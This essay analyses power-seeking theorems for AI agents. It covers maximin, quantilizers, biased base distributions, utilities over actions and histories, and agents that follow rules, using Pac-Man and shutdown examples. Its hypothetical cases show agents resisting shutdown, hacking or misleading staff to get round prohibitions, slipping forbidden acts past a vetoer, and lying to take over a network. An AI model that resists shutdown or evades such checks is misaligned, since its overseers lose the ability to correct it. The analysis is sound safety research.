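Maximin is not expected-utility-determined. A coin flip between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, and so does a coin flip between outcomes worth 6 and 4. A rule that depends only on expected utilities must treat the two alike, but a maximin agent chooses the second because its worst outcome is worth 4 instead of 0.

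Turner and Tadepalli don't discuss maximin, but their lemma about the two conditions (B.9) implies that maximin has the same tendency. If we relabel a lottery and the utility function together, each outcome keeps its utility under its new label. The worst outcome therefore has the same utility as before, so joint-permutation invariance holds. Order preservation holds because the agent's choices have probabilities.

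Suppose there are six outcomes with six different utilities. A contains one option, a coin flip between outcomes 1 and 2. B contains two options, a coin flip between outcomes 3 and 4 and another between outcomes 5 and 6. Swapping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 turns A's option into B's first option and leaves B's second unchanged. Swapping 1 with 5 and 2 with 6 turns A's option into B's second option and leaves B's first unchanged. B therefore contains two copies of A, so the lemma gives a tendency of strength 2.

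We can confirm this by counting the 720 ways to assign six different utilities to six outcomes. The three coin flips have the same structure, so each has the best worst outcome in a third of the assignments. A maximin agent chooses from A in 240 cases and from B in 480.

An expected utility maximiser and a maximin agent can choose differently. If the two outcomes in A are worth 10 and 0, and B contains one pair worth 6 and 3 and another worth 5 and 2, the maximiser chooses A for its average of 5, while the maximin agent chooses the pair worth 6 and 3. Across the orbit, both still choose B at least twice as often as A.

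Maximin is an extreme case of a family of rules that compare options by a fixed quantile of their utilities, such as the median, instead of the mean. *Quantile Maximization*, a decision theory paper, examines a person who chooses this way. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the idea to agents that learn from experience, and treats the minimum as the 0-quantile. Such an agent needs only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much better one is than another. Relabelling the outcomes in both the lottery and the ranking leaves the quantile at the same rank, so the lemma also covers these agents if they break ties at random.

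However, caution can reduce power-seeking when power brings risk. Suppose A offers outcome 1 for certain, while B offers a choice of two coin flips, one between outcomes 2 and 3 and the other between outcomes 4 and 5. B has more options but contains no copy of A. The values 1 to 5 can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways. An expected utility maximiser that breaks ties at random favours B in 72 of them, A in 40 and neither in eight. A maximin agent favours A in 64 and B in 56.

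The maximin agent leans towards A here because each coin flip gives it two chances of a bad outcome, and it considers only the worse one. So a worst-case rule could reduce power-seeking where gaining power means accepting wider gambles. It would not reduce power-seeking where power brings more options that are just as safe, and could even increase it if being switched off were the gamble and staying on were the safe choice.

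All the rules so far depend only on the utility function, or on the ranking it implies, and not on what the outcomes are. This property, together with the copies in the menu, produces the tendency. The proof does not depend on whether the rule maximises, takes averages or aims for high utility.

### Bias in the base distribution

A built-in bias is a tendency to choose particular options that remains when we permute the parameter. The simplest example is the Pac-Man who always goes to the ghost. Quantilizers allow weaker biases, because their base distribution can favour some options over others and doesn't change when we permute the utility function.

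Taylor intended the base to work this way. It might, for example, weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them. In MIRI's summary, seizing control of resources would count as "bizarre" under such a base, so a quantilizer would be less likely to do it even if it scored highly on the utility function. The same idea answers an old objection to satisficing, which is that a satisficer might build a maximiser and hand over the task because that is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer would tend not to do this if its base made such delegation rare enough.

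The proof for quantilizers fails if the base distribution gives the ghost more probability than the cherry. Turner and Tadepalli's argument relabels the base along with the options and the utility function, and it works only if this leaves the base unchanged, as it does when every option has the same probability.

For example, suppose the ghost stands for accepting shutdown, and the base distribution gives it a probability of .9 and each fruit .05. If the ghost is worth 10, a quantilizer favours it for every q, because it ranks first and has most of the base probability.

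If the ghost is worth 5, one fruit ranks above it. That fruit fills the first .05 of the top share and the ghost fills the next .9, so the fruit makes up more than half of the share only if q is below .1. If the ghost is worth 0, both fruits rank above it and together fill the first .1, so they make up more than half of the share only if q is below .2.

When q is below .1, four of the six permutations favour the fruit, as they do for a maximiser. Between .1 and .2, only two do, and the other four favour the ghost. Above .2, none of the six favours the fruit. At q = .15, for example, the rule breaks joint-permutation invariance because Pac-Man always chooses the ghost when it is the best outcome, but chooses the cherry only one time in three when the cherry is best and the ghost comes second.

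The same base has a similar effect on other rules. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for an agent that receives a reward but pays a penalty for straying from a base policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is a standard objective in reinforcement learning, and its solution makes the probability of each response y proportional to

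π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the base probability and R(y) the reward. This is softmax with β as the temperature, except that the base need not treat all options equally. If all base probabilities are the same, they cancel out, and ordinary softmax remains.

A best-of-k agent can also draw its options with unequal base probabilities. The table shows when each rule favours the fruit if the base probabilities are .9, .05 and .05 and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

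| Rule | No permutation favours fruit | Two of six do | Four of six do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | q above .2 | q between .1 and .2 | q below .1 |
| Softmax with a base | temperature above 3.77 | between 1.73 and 3.77 | below 1.73 |
| Best of k draws | k up to 6 | k from 7 to 13 | k of 14 or more |

In each row, the bias weakens as the agent selects more strongly for utility. If Pac-Man values the ghost at 0, seven draws give him a better than even chance of finding at least one fruit, because the chance that all seven give the ghost is .9⁷, or about .48. If he values the ghost at 5, he needs to draw the fruit worth 10, and it takes 14 draws to make that more likely than not.

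Milder optimisation can reduce the tendency to survive, but only because it leaves more of the choice to the base. We saw that it doesn't change the average chance of death when the base is equal. With this base, the average rises from one third for a quantilizer with a very small q to 0.9 when q is 1 and the agent copies the base.

### How far a bias can be trusted

Under every utility function, a q-quantilizer chooses each action at most 1/q times as often as the base does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). If the base gives B a total probability of b, the agent chooses from B with a probability of at most b/q. In the example above, b is .1, so if q is above .2, the agent chooses the fruit less than half the time, whatever its utility function.

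Suppose one in a million choices drawn from the base distribution seizes power. A quantilizer with q = .01 then seizes power in at most one in ten thousand choices, even if its utility function ranks seizing power first. This limit applies to the agent's particular goal, unlike an orbit-level count. MIRI reports a related bound by Taylor, which says that if every action does some harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from sampling the base distribution.

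How well this limit works depends on the base. People rarely try to take over governments, but they nearly always try to stay alive, and many save money and keep their options open. A base that copies human behaviour might therefore make a violent takeover very unlikely and still favour self-preservation. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that a quantilizer keeps the full tendency towards B if the base gives every option in B at least as much probability as any option in A. The Pac-Man example fits the conjecture when the base gives the ghost a probability of .2 and each fruit .4. Four permutations favour the fruit when q is below .4, and all six do when q is above .4.

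Repetition is another problem, because the limit of 1/q applies to a single choice and multiplies when an agent quantilizes at every step. With q = 0.1, ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing a whole policy at once avoids this multiplication, but the designer then needs a base distribution over policies.

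Operators could also undo the bias by accident. Suppose that 98% of the plans in the base do nothing worthwhile, 1% do something useful without seeking power, and 1% do something useful by seeking it. If the operators discard every useless plan and rerun the agent until it produces a useful one, the 98% no longer protects them, because half of the useful plans in the base seek power. The risk then depends on the share of useful plans in the base that seek power, which may be much higher than the share of all plans that do.

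Carey tested quantilizers with human demonstrations as their base in three simple games where the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but received reward for being as far to the right as possible, and a reinforcement learner trained on that reward stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished. The quantilizers did better by the designer's standard than the reward maximisers in all three games. Compared with an agent that simply imitated the demonstrations, they did clearly better in one game, though only with q = .01, and somewhat worse in the other two. The experiments don't test power-seeking, but they support the idea that a human base can limit the effect of a badly chosen reward, though much of the benefit seems to come from imitation.

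A base can also be biased unintentionally, because options that are equally likely under one description may not be under another. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. Suppose Pac-Man faces five forks in a row, with two directions at each. Of the 32 possible routes, one leads to the cherry, one to the apple and 30 to the ghost. The ghost has a probability of one third if his base is uniform over the three outcomes, but 30/32 if it is uniform over the routes. In the second case, a quantilizer with q above .125 never favours the fruit, however much he values each outcome.

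## Parameters over outcomes, actions and histories

So far, most parameters have been utility functions over outcomes. A parameter can also assign numbers to actions, or to complete records of what an agent does and sees. The theorem covers these cases too, but the favoured larger set then consists of actions or records, most of which may leave the agent with less power.

Maximising over outcomes requires an agent to look ahead. Turner described this on AXRP as a global perspective, in which the AI considers the range of outcomes it could bring about and uses a rule to pick the best. An agent that scores actions in themselves doesn't need to look ahead. It might press a button because it scores that action highly, whatever happens next.

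### First moves and final screens

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player starts on a platform above a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

Suppose an agent scores each of five possible first actions and takes the one with the highest score. Of the 120 ways to assign five different scores to these actions, 24 give "down" the highest score and 96 give it to another action, which is four times as many. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this procedure is fourfold retargetable away from "down", as is a learner that finds the best first action by trial and error.

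Now suppose the agent will die unless it goes down. This doesn't affect the scores, so the agent dies in 96 of the 120 cases. An agent that cares about where it ends up will usually go down, because it can reach many more places alive than dead. Permuting its utilities can redirect it from one room to another, but the permutations won't spread its first move evenly over the five actions, because four of them lead to the same outcome, death.

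Turner and Tadepalli then consider an agent that plays for 1,000 steps and cares only about the last screen it sees. The reward function gives each possible screen a number, and the agent brings about the screen with the highest number. Leaving the first room makes many more screens possible, because the agent can then see other rooms, collect other combinations of items and reach other scores. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the rest by at least n to one, the agent has an orbit-level tendency of strength n to leave.

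An agent can leave the first room and come back, so a last screen that shows the first room doesn't prove that the agent stayed there. The proof counts all such screens as "staying", which overstates how often the agent stays. Even so, the agent ends more often on screens that require leaving, so correcting the overcount can only strengthen the conclusion.

Turner and Tadepalli list retargetability over actions among the situations in which their results are not worrying or do not apply. They say it "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful". People usually care whether a robot cleans a room, not whether it begins by moving its left arm. To give the robot a different job, they need to change the result it works towards.

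### A corridor and a hall

A longer sequence of actions makes the contrast much larger. Suppose an agent presses one of four buttons at each of ten steps down a corridor. One sequence of ten presses opens a hall, where the agent can choose any of 100 end states. Every other sequence leads to the same end state outside.

If the agent maximises a utility function over the 101 end states, and no two have the same utility, the best state is in the hall for 100 of every 101 permutations of the function. The agent then works backwards from that state to the buttons it must press. This assumes that the agent knows, or can find out, which sequence opens the hall.

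Suppose the parameter is a table with a score for each button at each step, 40 scores in all, and the agent presses the highest-scoring button each time. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If the scores are all different, permuting them makes the agent press each sequence equally often, because relabelling the buttons at one step has no effect on the other steps. The agent enters the hall in one of every 1,048,576 permutations. Picking one button for each step at random gives the same odds.

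This agent would press the same buttons even if it maximised its total score over all ten steps, because no press changes the scores available later. If the agent instead wanted to press red buttons as many times as possible over the coming years, each press would be an outcome it wanted to bring about, and it would have a reason to stay switched on.

An agent that scores actions doesn't always avoid power, either. If one sequence switched the agent off and all the others kept it running, the same table would keep it running in all but one case in 1,048,576. Its tendencies depend on how many action sequences happen to preserve its power. But an agent that scores end states will seek out the one sequence that leads to more end states.

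Even then, the agent tends towards power only over things it can affect, which may not include people. Imagine a universe in two halves that can never influence each other, with people in one half and an AI in the other. If the AI considers only what its actions cause, no option gives it more power over people than any other. It might still try to survive and gather resources in its own half, but it has no reason to try to take anything from the people. To conclude that power-seeking leads to conflict with people, we also have to assume that the AI can affect them or the things they need.

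### Goals about whole histories

An agent may also care about how it reaches an end state. An *action-observation history* is a complete record of what the agent does and sees. A utility function over such histories can assign one route higher utility than another even if both lead to the same end state.

Suppose a robot paints a strip of ten squares. It can paint the first square red or blue, and each of the other nine in any of four colours. If it starts with red, its brush jams and the other squares stay blank, but it can still choose colours and send commands to the brush. There are 4⁹, or 262,144, ways to choose the last nine colours.

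The table shows how many different things the robot can bring about after each opening move, assuming that the robot maximises utility and that no two of these things have the same utility.

| What the utility function covers | Possibilities after red | Possibilities after blue | Permutations that favour red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the last square | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| The whole strip | 1 | 262,144 | 1 in 262,145 |
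| The strip and every command | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1 in 2 |

The tendency to keep the brush working is strongest when the robot's utility depends on the whole strip, and vanishes when it also depends on the robot's commands. In the last row, every history that starts with red has a counterpart that starts with blue and continues with the same commands. Swapping the utilities within each pair turns any utility function that favours red into one that favours blue, and vice versa, so neither opening move has an advantage.

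This result depends on counting the commands that the robot sends after the jam. If the record ended when the brush jammed, there would be only one history after red, and blue would again have the advantage, by 262,144 to one. Unlike a robot with a jammed brush, a switched-off robot can't send commands. The tendency to avoid shutdown may therefore remain even when the utility function covers actions, unless the modeller lets the agent go on "acting" after shutdown.

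In the corridor, the agent presses ten buttons whether or not it reaches the hall. Of the possible histories, 1,048,575 end outside the hall and 100 end in it, one for each end state there. A utility function over histories therefore favours the hall in 100 of every 1,048,675 permutations, or about one in 10,500.

Most of these utility functions have no pattern that a person would recognise as a goal. They may rank one sequence of button presses highest and a nearly identical sequence lowest, so an agent that maximises one of them will seem to press buttons at random.

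But a utility function over histories can also be an ordinary goal, which ignores the actions and depends only on the results. If we allow the painting robot only such goals, all the histories that start with red must have the same utility, because they all produce the same strip. Swapping them with the histories that start with blue would usually give them different utilities from one another, so the new utility function would not be allowed. This breaks the second condition of the retargetability theorem. The swap can no longer balance red against blue, so the tendency to keep the brush working returns.

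We can't conclude that an agent is safe just because its utility function is defined over histories. We also need to know whether the function depends on the agent's actions or only on their results.

### Rewards built from features

Designers usually base reward on a few features, such as points in a game or the amount of dirt left on a floor, rather than choosing a separate reward for every state. They can then change only the weight of each feature, so there are far fewer permutations to count.

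Turner and Tadepalli analyse a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which the reward is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds at the end, with one weight each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other possibilities. Swapping the key's weight with that of any of the other three items gives a tendency of strength 3 to leave the room.

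That guarantee is much weaker than the one for rewards on individual screens, but features can also strengthen a tendency. Suppose there are 100 end states in the hall and 100 outside, so that permuting the end states' utilities favours neither side. Now suppose utility depends only on colour, all the end states outside are grey, and those in the hall come in four other colours. The agent then enters the hall under four out of five permutations of the colours' utilities. If everything in the hall were white instead, neither side would be favoured.

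When all the weights are negative, the best outcome for the agent in Montezuma's Revenge is to finish with an empty inventory, which it can do inside or outside the first room. Turner and Tadepalli assume that it picks at random among the screens that show this. Most of these require leaving, so it usually leaves. An agent that stayed put whenever moving brought no benefit would remain in the room under every permutation of these weights. That orbit alone would be enough to refute the claim of a general tendency to leave.

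Permuting the weights moves them between features but doesn't change their signs. Suppose one door lets the agent gain either a coin or a gem, and another lets it give one of them away. If both weights are negative, meaning the agent dislikes having either item, it chooses to give one away, and it still does after we swap the weights. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a general tendency to gain resources here, although most people would say the first door offers more power.

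### Does everything maximise some utility function?

A common objection to the distinction between outcomes and actions is that every agent, even one that seems only to follow rules, maximises a utility function. Whatever an agent does, it maximises the function that assigns 1 to the history it produces and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches.

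This is true for utility functions over histories. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes, any behaviour is consistent with some utility function that ranks the resulting history highest. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to argue that maximising some utility function doesn't show that an agent is goal-directed, since not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound, but maintains that consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour are still connected in an important way.

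The objection fails for utility functions over states. Suppose a guard can stand at either of two posts and, at each moment, can stay or walk to the other. The guard always alternates. Let the guard's utility be the total reward for the posts visited, with later rewards counting somewhat less. If one post has a higher reward, the guard would do better by going there and staying. Alternating is therefore optimal only if both posts have the same reward, but then every other way of moving between them is optimal too, so the rewards don't explain why the guard alternates.

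We could fix this by rewarding the guard for changing posts, but then the reward would depend on the guard's actions or history and not just on the current post. That is a good way to describe the guard, but the 2021 theorem's prediction of a tendency to keep options open doesn't apply to this kind of utility function.

A utility function can describe an agent's behaviour without controlling it. The Pac-Man who always goes to the ghost behaves as if the ghost were worth 1 and the fruits 0. Swapping these numbers can't redirect him, because he never uses them. The retargetability theorem requires a parameter that the decision procedure takes as input, so inferring a utility function from the agent's past behaviour isn't enough.

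To predict that an agent will seek power, we therefore need a reason to think its choices depend on outcomes. The fact that some utility function fits its behaviour doesn't give us one.

### Liking or disliking power for its own sake

An agent can also care about both outcomes and actions. For example, it might dislike seeking power so much that it refuses to do so even when power would serve its other goals. Tarsney acknowledges that if such aversions are possible, we can't be certain that an agent will pursue any particular instrumental goal, because it might dislike the required action too much.

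Tarsney guesses that agents with preferences about their own actions would still tend to seek power. If we know nothing about an agent's preferences, Tarsney argues, it is natural to suppose that an aversion to power-seeking is "no more or less likely" than an attraction to it. These possibilities would balance out, and the usefulness of power would still be a reason to seek it.

We can test this in the corridor. Suppose the utility of each end state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. If the agent places no value on power itself, it enters the hall about 99% of the time. Now add a bonus or a penalty of 0.5 for entering, with equal probability. The agent nearly always enters with the bonus and enters about 49% of the time with the penalty, so overall it enters in about three quarters of cases. If the bonus or penalty is greater than 1, it outweighs any difference between end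 states, and the agent enters exactly half the time.

The attraction and aversion weaken the tendency but never reverse it, both here and more generally. Suppose the powerful option B contains a copy of the alternative A, and all permutations of the utility function are equally likely. The best result in the copy is then as likely to beat the best result in A by a given amount as to fall short by that amount. Adding an independent term that is equally likely to be a bonus or a penalty of the same size preserves this balance, and anything else in B can only make B more attractive. The agent is therefore at least as likely to choose B as A, as Tarsney suspected, though the tendency may be much weaker than before.

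This argument treats "seeking power" as a single action that the agent likes or dislikes. If the agent instead has preferences about many smaller actions, the same kind of ignorance can lead to a very different conclusion. Suppose that the agent in the corridor has an independent random liking between 0 and 1 for each button at each step, and adds its likings for the buttons it presses to the utility of its end state. Its liking for its favourite of the four buttons is 0.8 on average, while its liking for the button it must press to reach the hall is 0.5 on average. By opening the hall, the agent therefore loses about 0.3 per step, or 3 in total, while a better end state can add at most 1. The agent enters the hall in fewer than one case in 500.

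If we make the agent's preferences about the buttons a hundred times weaker, the average penalty falls to 0.03 and the agent enters about 96% of the time. In both versions, it is as likely to prefer the sequence that opens the hall as any other particular sequence. The results differ because there are over a million other sequences, and because the agent's preferences about actions may be strong or weak compared with its preferences about outcomes. We can't infer from our ignorance of the agent's preferences how strong they are, or whether they concern power itself or the individual actions that lead to it.

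The assumption of ignorance may also be wrong for real AI systems. Tarsney accepts that they could predictably have values that make them unlikely to seek power, and doesn't argue that their goals will be random. Developers who have tried to train an aversion to power into a system know something about its preferences. They would consider an attraction to power as likely as an aversion only if they thought their training was as likely to backfire as to work.

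## Agents that follow rules

A developer can forbid an AI system to seize power, but whether the power-seeking theorems still apply depends on how the decision procedure incorporates the prohibition. "An agent that follows rules" can describe at least five designs. They differ in their parameter, which is the input whose entries we permute to test for retargetability.

| Design | Parameter |
|---|---|
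| Looks up each response in a fixed table | None |
| Pursues a goal but never performs a forbidden act | The goal |
| Pursues a goal and pays a fixed penalty for some acts | The goal |
| Obeys whatever list of rules it receives | The list of rules |
| Keeps rule violations to a minimum | The number of violations it attributes to each outcome |

### A fixed table of responses

The simplest rule-following agent looks up its situation in a table and takes the action listed there. If the entry for a shutdown request is "switch off", the agent will switch off no matter what utility function we give it, because it never uses one. Like the Pac-Man that always goes to the ghost, it isn't retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli list such procedures among the cases where their results don't apply.

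If the entry were "block the switch", the agent would stay on under every utility function. Either way, the table acts as a built-in bias, and the agent's safety depends on what its designer wrote there.

We could also treat the table itself as the parameter. Suppose it has five situations and five different responses, with "switch off" as the response to a shutdown request. Of the 120 ways to rearrange the responses, 24 leave "switch off" where it was. In the other 96, the agent does something else when asked to shut down, such as reporting the weather. The procedure is therefore fourfold retargetable away from shutdown, but these agents aren't trying to stay on. Some of them would switch themselves off when asked about the weather. This is another parameter that varies single acts without taking account of where they lead.

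Tables also become too large to write. A robot with 40 sensors, each either on or off, can face more than a trillion combinations of readings. A designer who can't list a response for each combination may instead let the agent choose its own actions and forbid only a few.

### A goal within fixed prohibitions

Philosophers call a rule of this kind a *side constraint*. It limits what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals, but the agent doesn't aim at anything by obeying it.

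Suppose an AI agent's operators plan to shut it down. The agent could let them. It could ask for a transfer and end up running either a library or a greenhouse. Or it could hack its way into running a bank, a power station or a newspaper. Its utility function gives each of these six outcomes a different value.

With no rules, a maximiser stays on under 600 of the 720 permutations (5/6) of its utility function. If a rule forbids hacking, its only options are shutdown, the library and the greenhouse, and it stays on under 480 permutations (2/3).

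The rule removes some options but leaves the goal retargetable. Whenever the agent accepts shutdown, swapping shutdown's utility with the library's or the greenhouse's makes it stay on, so the procedure is twofold retargetable away from shutdown. In general, if the rules leave k ways of staying on, each leading to a different outcome, the agent stays on under k/(k + 1) of the permutations of the utilities. A rule that removes 900 of 1,000 ways lowers this share only from 99.9% to 99%. The rules have to remove nearly all the ways of staying on to lower it much.

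But survival may not be what we most want to prevent. The agent's favourite outcome requires hacking in 360 of the 720 permutations, so it hacks in those cases without the rule and in none with it. The rule therefore does what an operator wants if they fear losing the power station and don't mind an AI that asks to run a greenhouse.

In those 360 cases, the agent still ranks a forbidden outcome highest, which gives it a reason to look for loopholes. If it can take over the power station by misleading an employee instead of hacking, and no rule forbids this, it has three permitted ways to stay on, so the share rises to 3/4.

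In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for absolute prohibitions despite this problem. One argument is that an AI that wants to kill millions of people is probably misaligned, meaning that it doesn't behave as its developers want. Suppose that, before observing the AI, the developers put the chance that they would want the killing at one in a million and the chance that the AI is misaligned at one in a hundred. If the AI turns out to want the killing, it is ten thousand times more likely to be misaligned than to be right about their wishes, so a prohibition would almost always stop a mistake.

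Barrington applies the same idea to shutdown. Earlier proposals tried to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses its off button, which requires balancing its utilities very precisely. An AI with absolute duties can prefer that nobody presses the button, as long as it has one duty not to interfere and another to comply. In our example, these duties would forbid every way of resisting shutdown, which would lower the share of goals that favour survival to zero. But the duties need precise wording, because an agent that prefers to stay on might still make itself so useful that nobody wants to press the button.

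Barrington suggests building such an agent from two parts, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with an unacceptable risk of violating a duty. The maximiser can affect the world only through acts that the vetoer allows, so it should learn not to propose acts that will be blocked. But it could also learn which forbidden acts the vetoer fails to recognise. If the vetoer has an independent 1% chance of missing each forbidden act and the maximiser tries 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

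### How much risk a prohibition allows

An absolute rule against killing also needs a way to deal with risk. D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that almost any act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent that refused every such act could do almost nothing. A fixed limit, such as forbidding acts with more than a 1% chance of killing, doesn't tell the agent what to do when all its options exceed the limit. Even then, the agent needs to prefer causing a thousand deaths to causing human extinction.

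Barrington's solution ranks duties above value but rounds off small risks. The agent first estimates how seriously each act would violate its duties, multiplying the severity of the violation by its probability, and rounds the result. It compares the value of the acts only if their rounded results tie. Suppose killing one person counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1% risk of killing one person counts as 0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take that risk for a good enough reason. A 1% risk of killing a billion people counts as ten million, so rounding does not remove it.

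An agent like this doesn't maximise expected value, as Barrington shows with an example in which Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber. Exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and not pulling it will do nothing. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If he knew that the loaded chamber was next, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew that an empty one was next, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, so the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he should pull the trigger because of the lives he might save. An expected value maximiser would never choose an act that it would reject whichever way the uncertainty turned out.

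The retargetability theorem still applies to an agent that chooses this way. If the agent facing shutdown did so, neither accepting shutdown nor asking for a transfer would violate a duty, so it would choose by value among shutdown, the library and the greenhouse. If we permute its values and keep its duties fixed, it still stays on in two thirds of the cases.

Rounding also creates a loophole. The agent could split an act that would certainly kill someone into a hundred steps, each with a 1% risk that rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent accumulates risk.

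*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, handles risk less formally. It contains a few "hard constraints", such as never helping with a biological weapons attack. They apply when Claude would knowingly do something in a forbidden category, or thinks an act quite likely falls into one. In less certain cases, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh all the relevant considerations.

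### A goal with a fixed penalty

Strict deontology forbids killing one innocent person even to save a million others. Many deontologists find this hard to accept, and prefer a moderate version in which the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for helping, but not infinitely so. An agent that follows the moderate version can break a rule if it gains enough. We can represent this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the utility of acts that break a rule.

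Suppose Pac-Man gets a penalty for escaping the ghost. This has the same effect as a bonus for going to the ghost, because a maximiser's choice depends only on the differences between utilities. The table shows how he chooses if the ghost, cherry and apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Bonus for the ghost | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Permutations favouring fruit / ghost |
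|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | ghost | fruit | fruit | 4 / 2 |
| Between 5 and 10 | ghost | ghost | fruit | 2 / 4 |
| Above 10 | ghost | ghost | ghost | 0 / 6 |

The bonus is a built-in bias because it stays with the ghost when we permute the utilities. A bonus below 5 changes none of Pac-Man's choices. A bonus between 5 and 10 reverses the tendency and makes Pac-Man twofold retargetable from the fruit to the ghost. With a bonus above 10, no permutation makes him choose a fruit, so the penalty works like a prohibition.

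These thresholds depend on the size of the utilities. If the three outcomes are worth 1,000, 500 and 0, a bonus of 20 has no effect. If they are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, a bonus of 2 makes Pac-Man choose the ghost every time. An orbit-level tendency has to hold in every orbit, so no fixed bonus can produce a general tendency to accept shutdown. But any fixed bonus, however small, breaks the general tendency to survive, because it determines the choice in orbits where the utilities are close together. To predict a penalty's effect, a designer has to know how much the agent could gain by incurring it.

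Extra options also make a penalty less effective. In the corridor example, where each end state's utility was a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that paid a penalty of 0.5 for entering the hall entered about 49% of the time, because one of the hall's 100 end states was often worth the penalty. With only two end states in the hall, it would enter about 21% of the time. Adding end states could never raise the rate above 50%, because nothing in the hall is worth the penalty when the state outside has a utility above 0.5.

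A fixed penalty could therefore restrain an agent while it has few opportunities but fail once it has many. A prohibition doesn't weaken as opportunities increase, although the new opportunities may include more loopholes.

### When the list of rules is the parameter

So far, we have permuted the agent's goals and kept the rules fixed. Now suppose the agent has no goal of its own and obeys whatever list of rules it receives.

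Suppose each list forbids three of the six outcomes in the shutdown example, and the agent chooses among the other three with equal probability. There are 20 such lists. Under the ten that forbid shutdown, the agent always stays on. The other ten permit shutdown and two outcomes in which the agent stays on, so it stays on with probability 2/3. The agent is therefore more likely to stay on than to shut down under every list.

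No list favours shutdown, so the agent counts as retargetable only in the trivial sense. Longer lists can change this.

| Outcomes forbidden | Number of lists | Favour survival | Favour shutdown | Favour neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Five | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

When the rules permit only one outcome, the agent is fivefold retargetable away from shutdown. If the permitted outcome is shutdown, we can change the rules to permit any one of the other five instead, and the agent will choose that outcome.

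Giving the agent a fixed goal doesn't remove the tendency. Suppose each list forbids three outcomes and the agent picks its favourite from those that remain. If it likes shutdown best, it stays on only under the 10 of the 20 lists that forbid shutdown. If shutdown is its second choice, it stays on under 14 lists and shuts down under six, and the number that leave it on rises as it ranks shutdown lower.

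Most real rules forbid acts, such as lying, rather than outcomes, such as running a bank, and this can reverse the result. Suppose an operator is reaching for the off switch and the agent has six possible acts. Five of them end in shutdown: waiting, saving its work, writing a log, dimming its screen and saying goodbye. The sixth, cutting the cable to the switch, prevents it. There are 20 possible lists that forbid three of the six acts. If the agent chooses evenly among the acts its list allows, it never cuts the cable under ten of the lists and cuts it with probability one third under the other ten. Shutdown is the more likely outcome under all 20 lists because five of the six acts lead to it.

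Neither count is much evidence about rules that someone has chosen carefully. Few developers would forbid shutting down an AI, yet half of the 20 lists of outcomes forbid it. How training puts rules into a system, and who chooses them, is a separate matter.

A system can also receive some of its rules while it is in use. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. An instruction can restrict acts, such as "never give medical advice", or set a goal, such as "keep this website online". An agent that obeys the second kind has to work out which acts will achieve the goal, so its parameter again ranges over outcomes. An agent told to keep a website online, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off.

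### Never breaking a rule and minimising violations

The rule "never lie" and the goal "keep lies to a minimum" can require opposite acts. If lying now would prevent more lies later, the goal may require the agent to lie, but the rule still forbids it.

Suppose an AI agent will be replaced if it accepts shutdown. It could honestly ask to stay on, and would then tell two lies by mistake over the coming year. Or it could tell five lies to gain control of a communications network, which it would use to stop other people from lying. The table lists the number of lies that would follow each choice.

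| | Accept shutdown | Ask to stay on | Take over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own lies | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Its replacement's lies | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Other people's lies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,050 | 1,002 | 105 |

An agent that must never knowingly lie can't take over the network, but it can either accept shutdown or ask to stay on. An agent that minimises its own lies accepts shutdown, because it tells none once it is switched off. If it also counts its replacement's lies, it asks to stay on, and if it couldn't ask, it would tell the five lies to prevent its replacement's 50. An agent that minimises everyone's lies takes over the network.

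The number of violations is a utility function with its sign reversed, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers agents that minimise as well as those that maximise. If each of the six outcomes in the shutdown example involves a different number of violations, the agent stays on under 5/6 of all permutations of these numbers.

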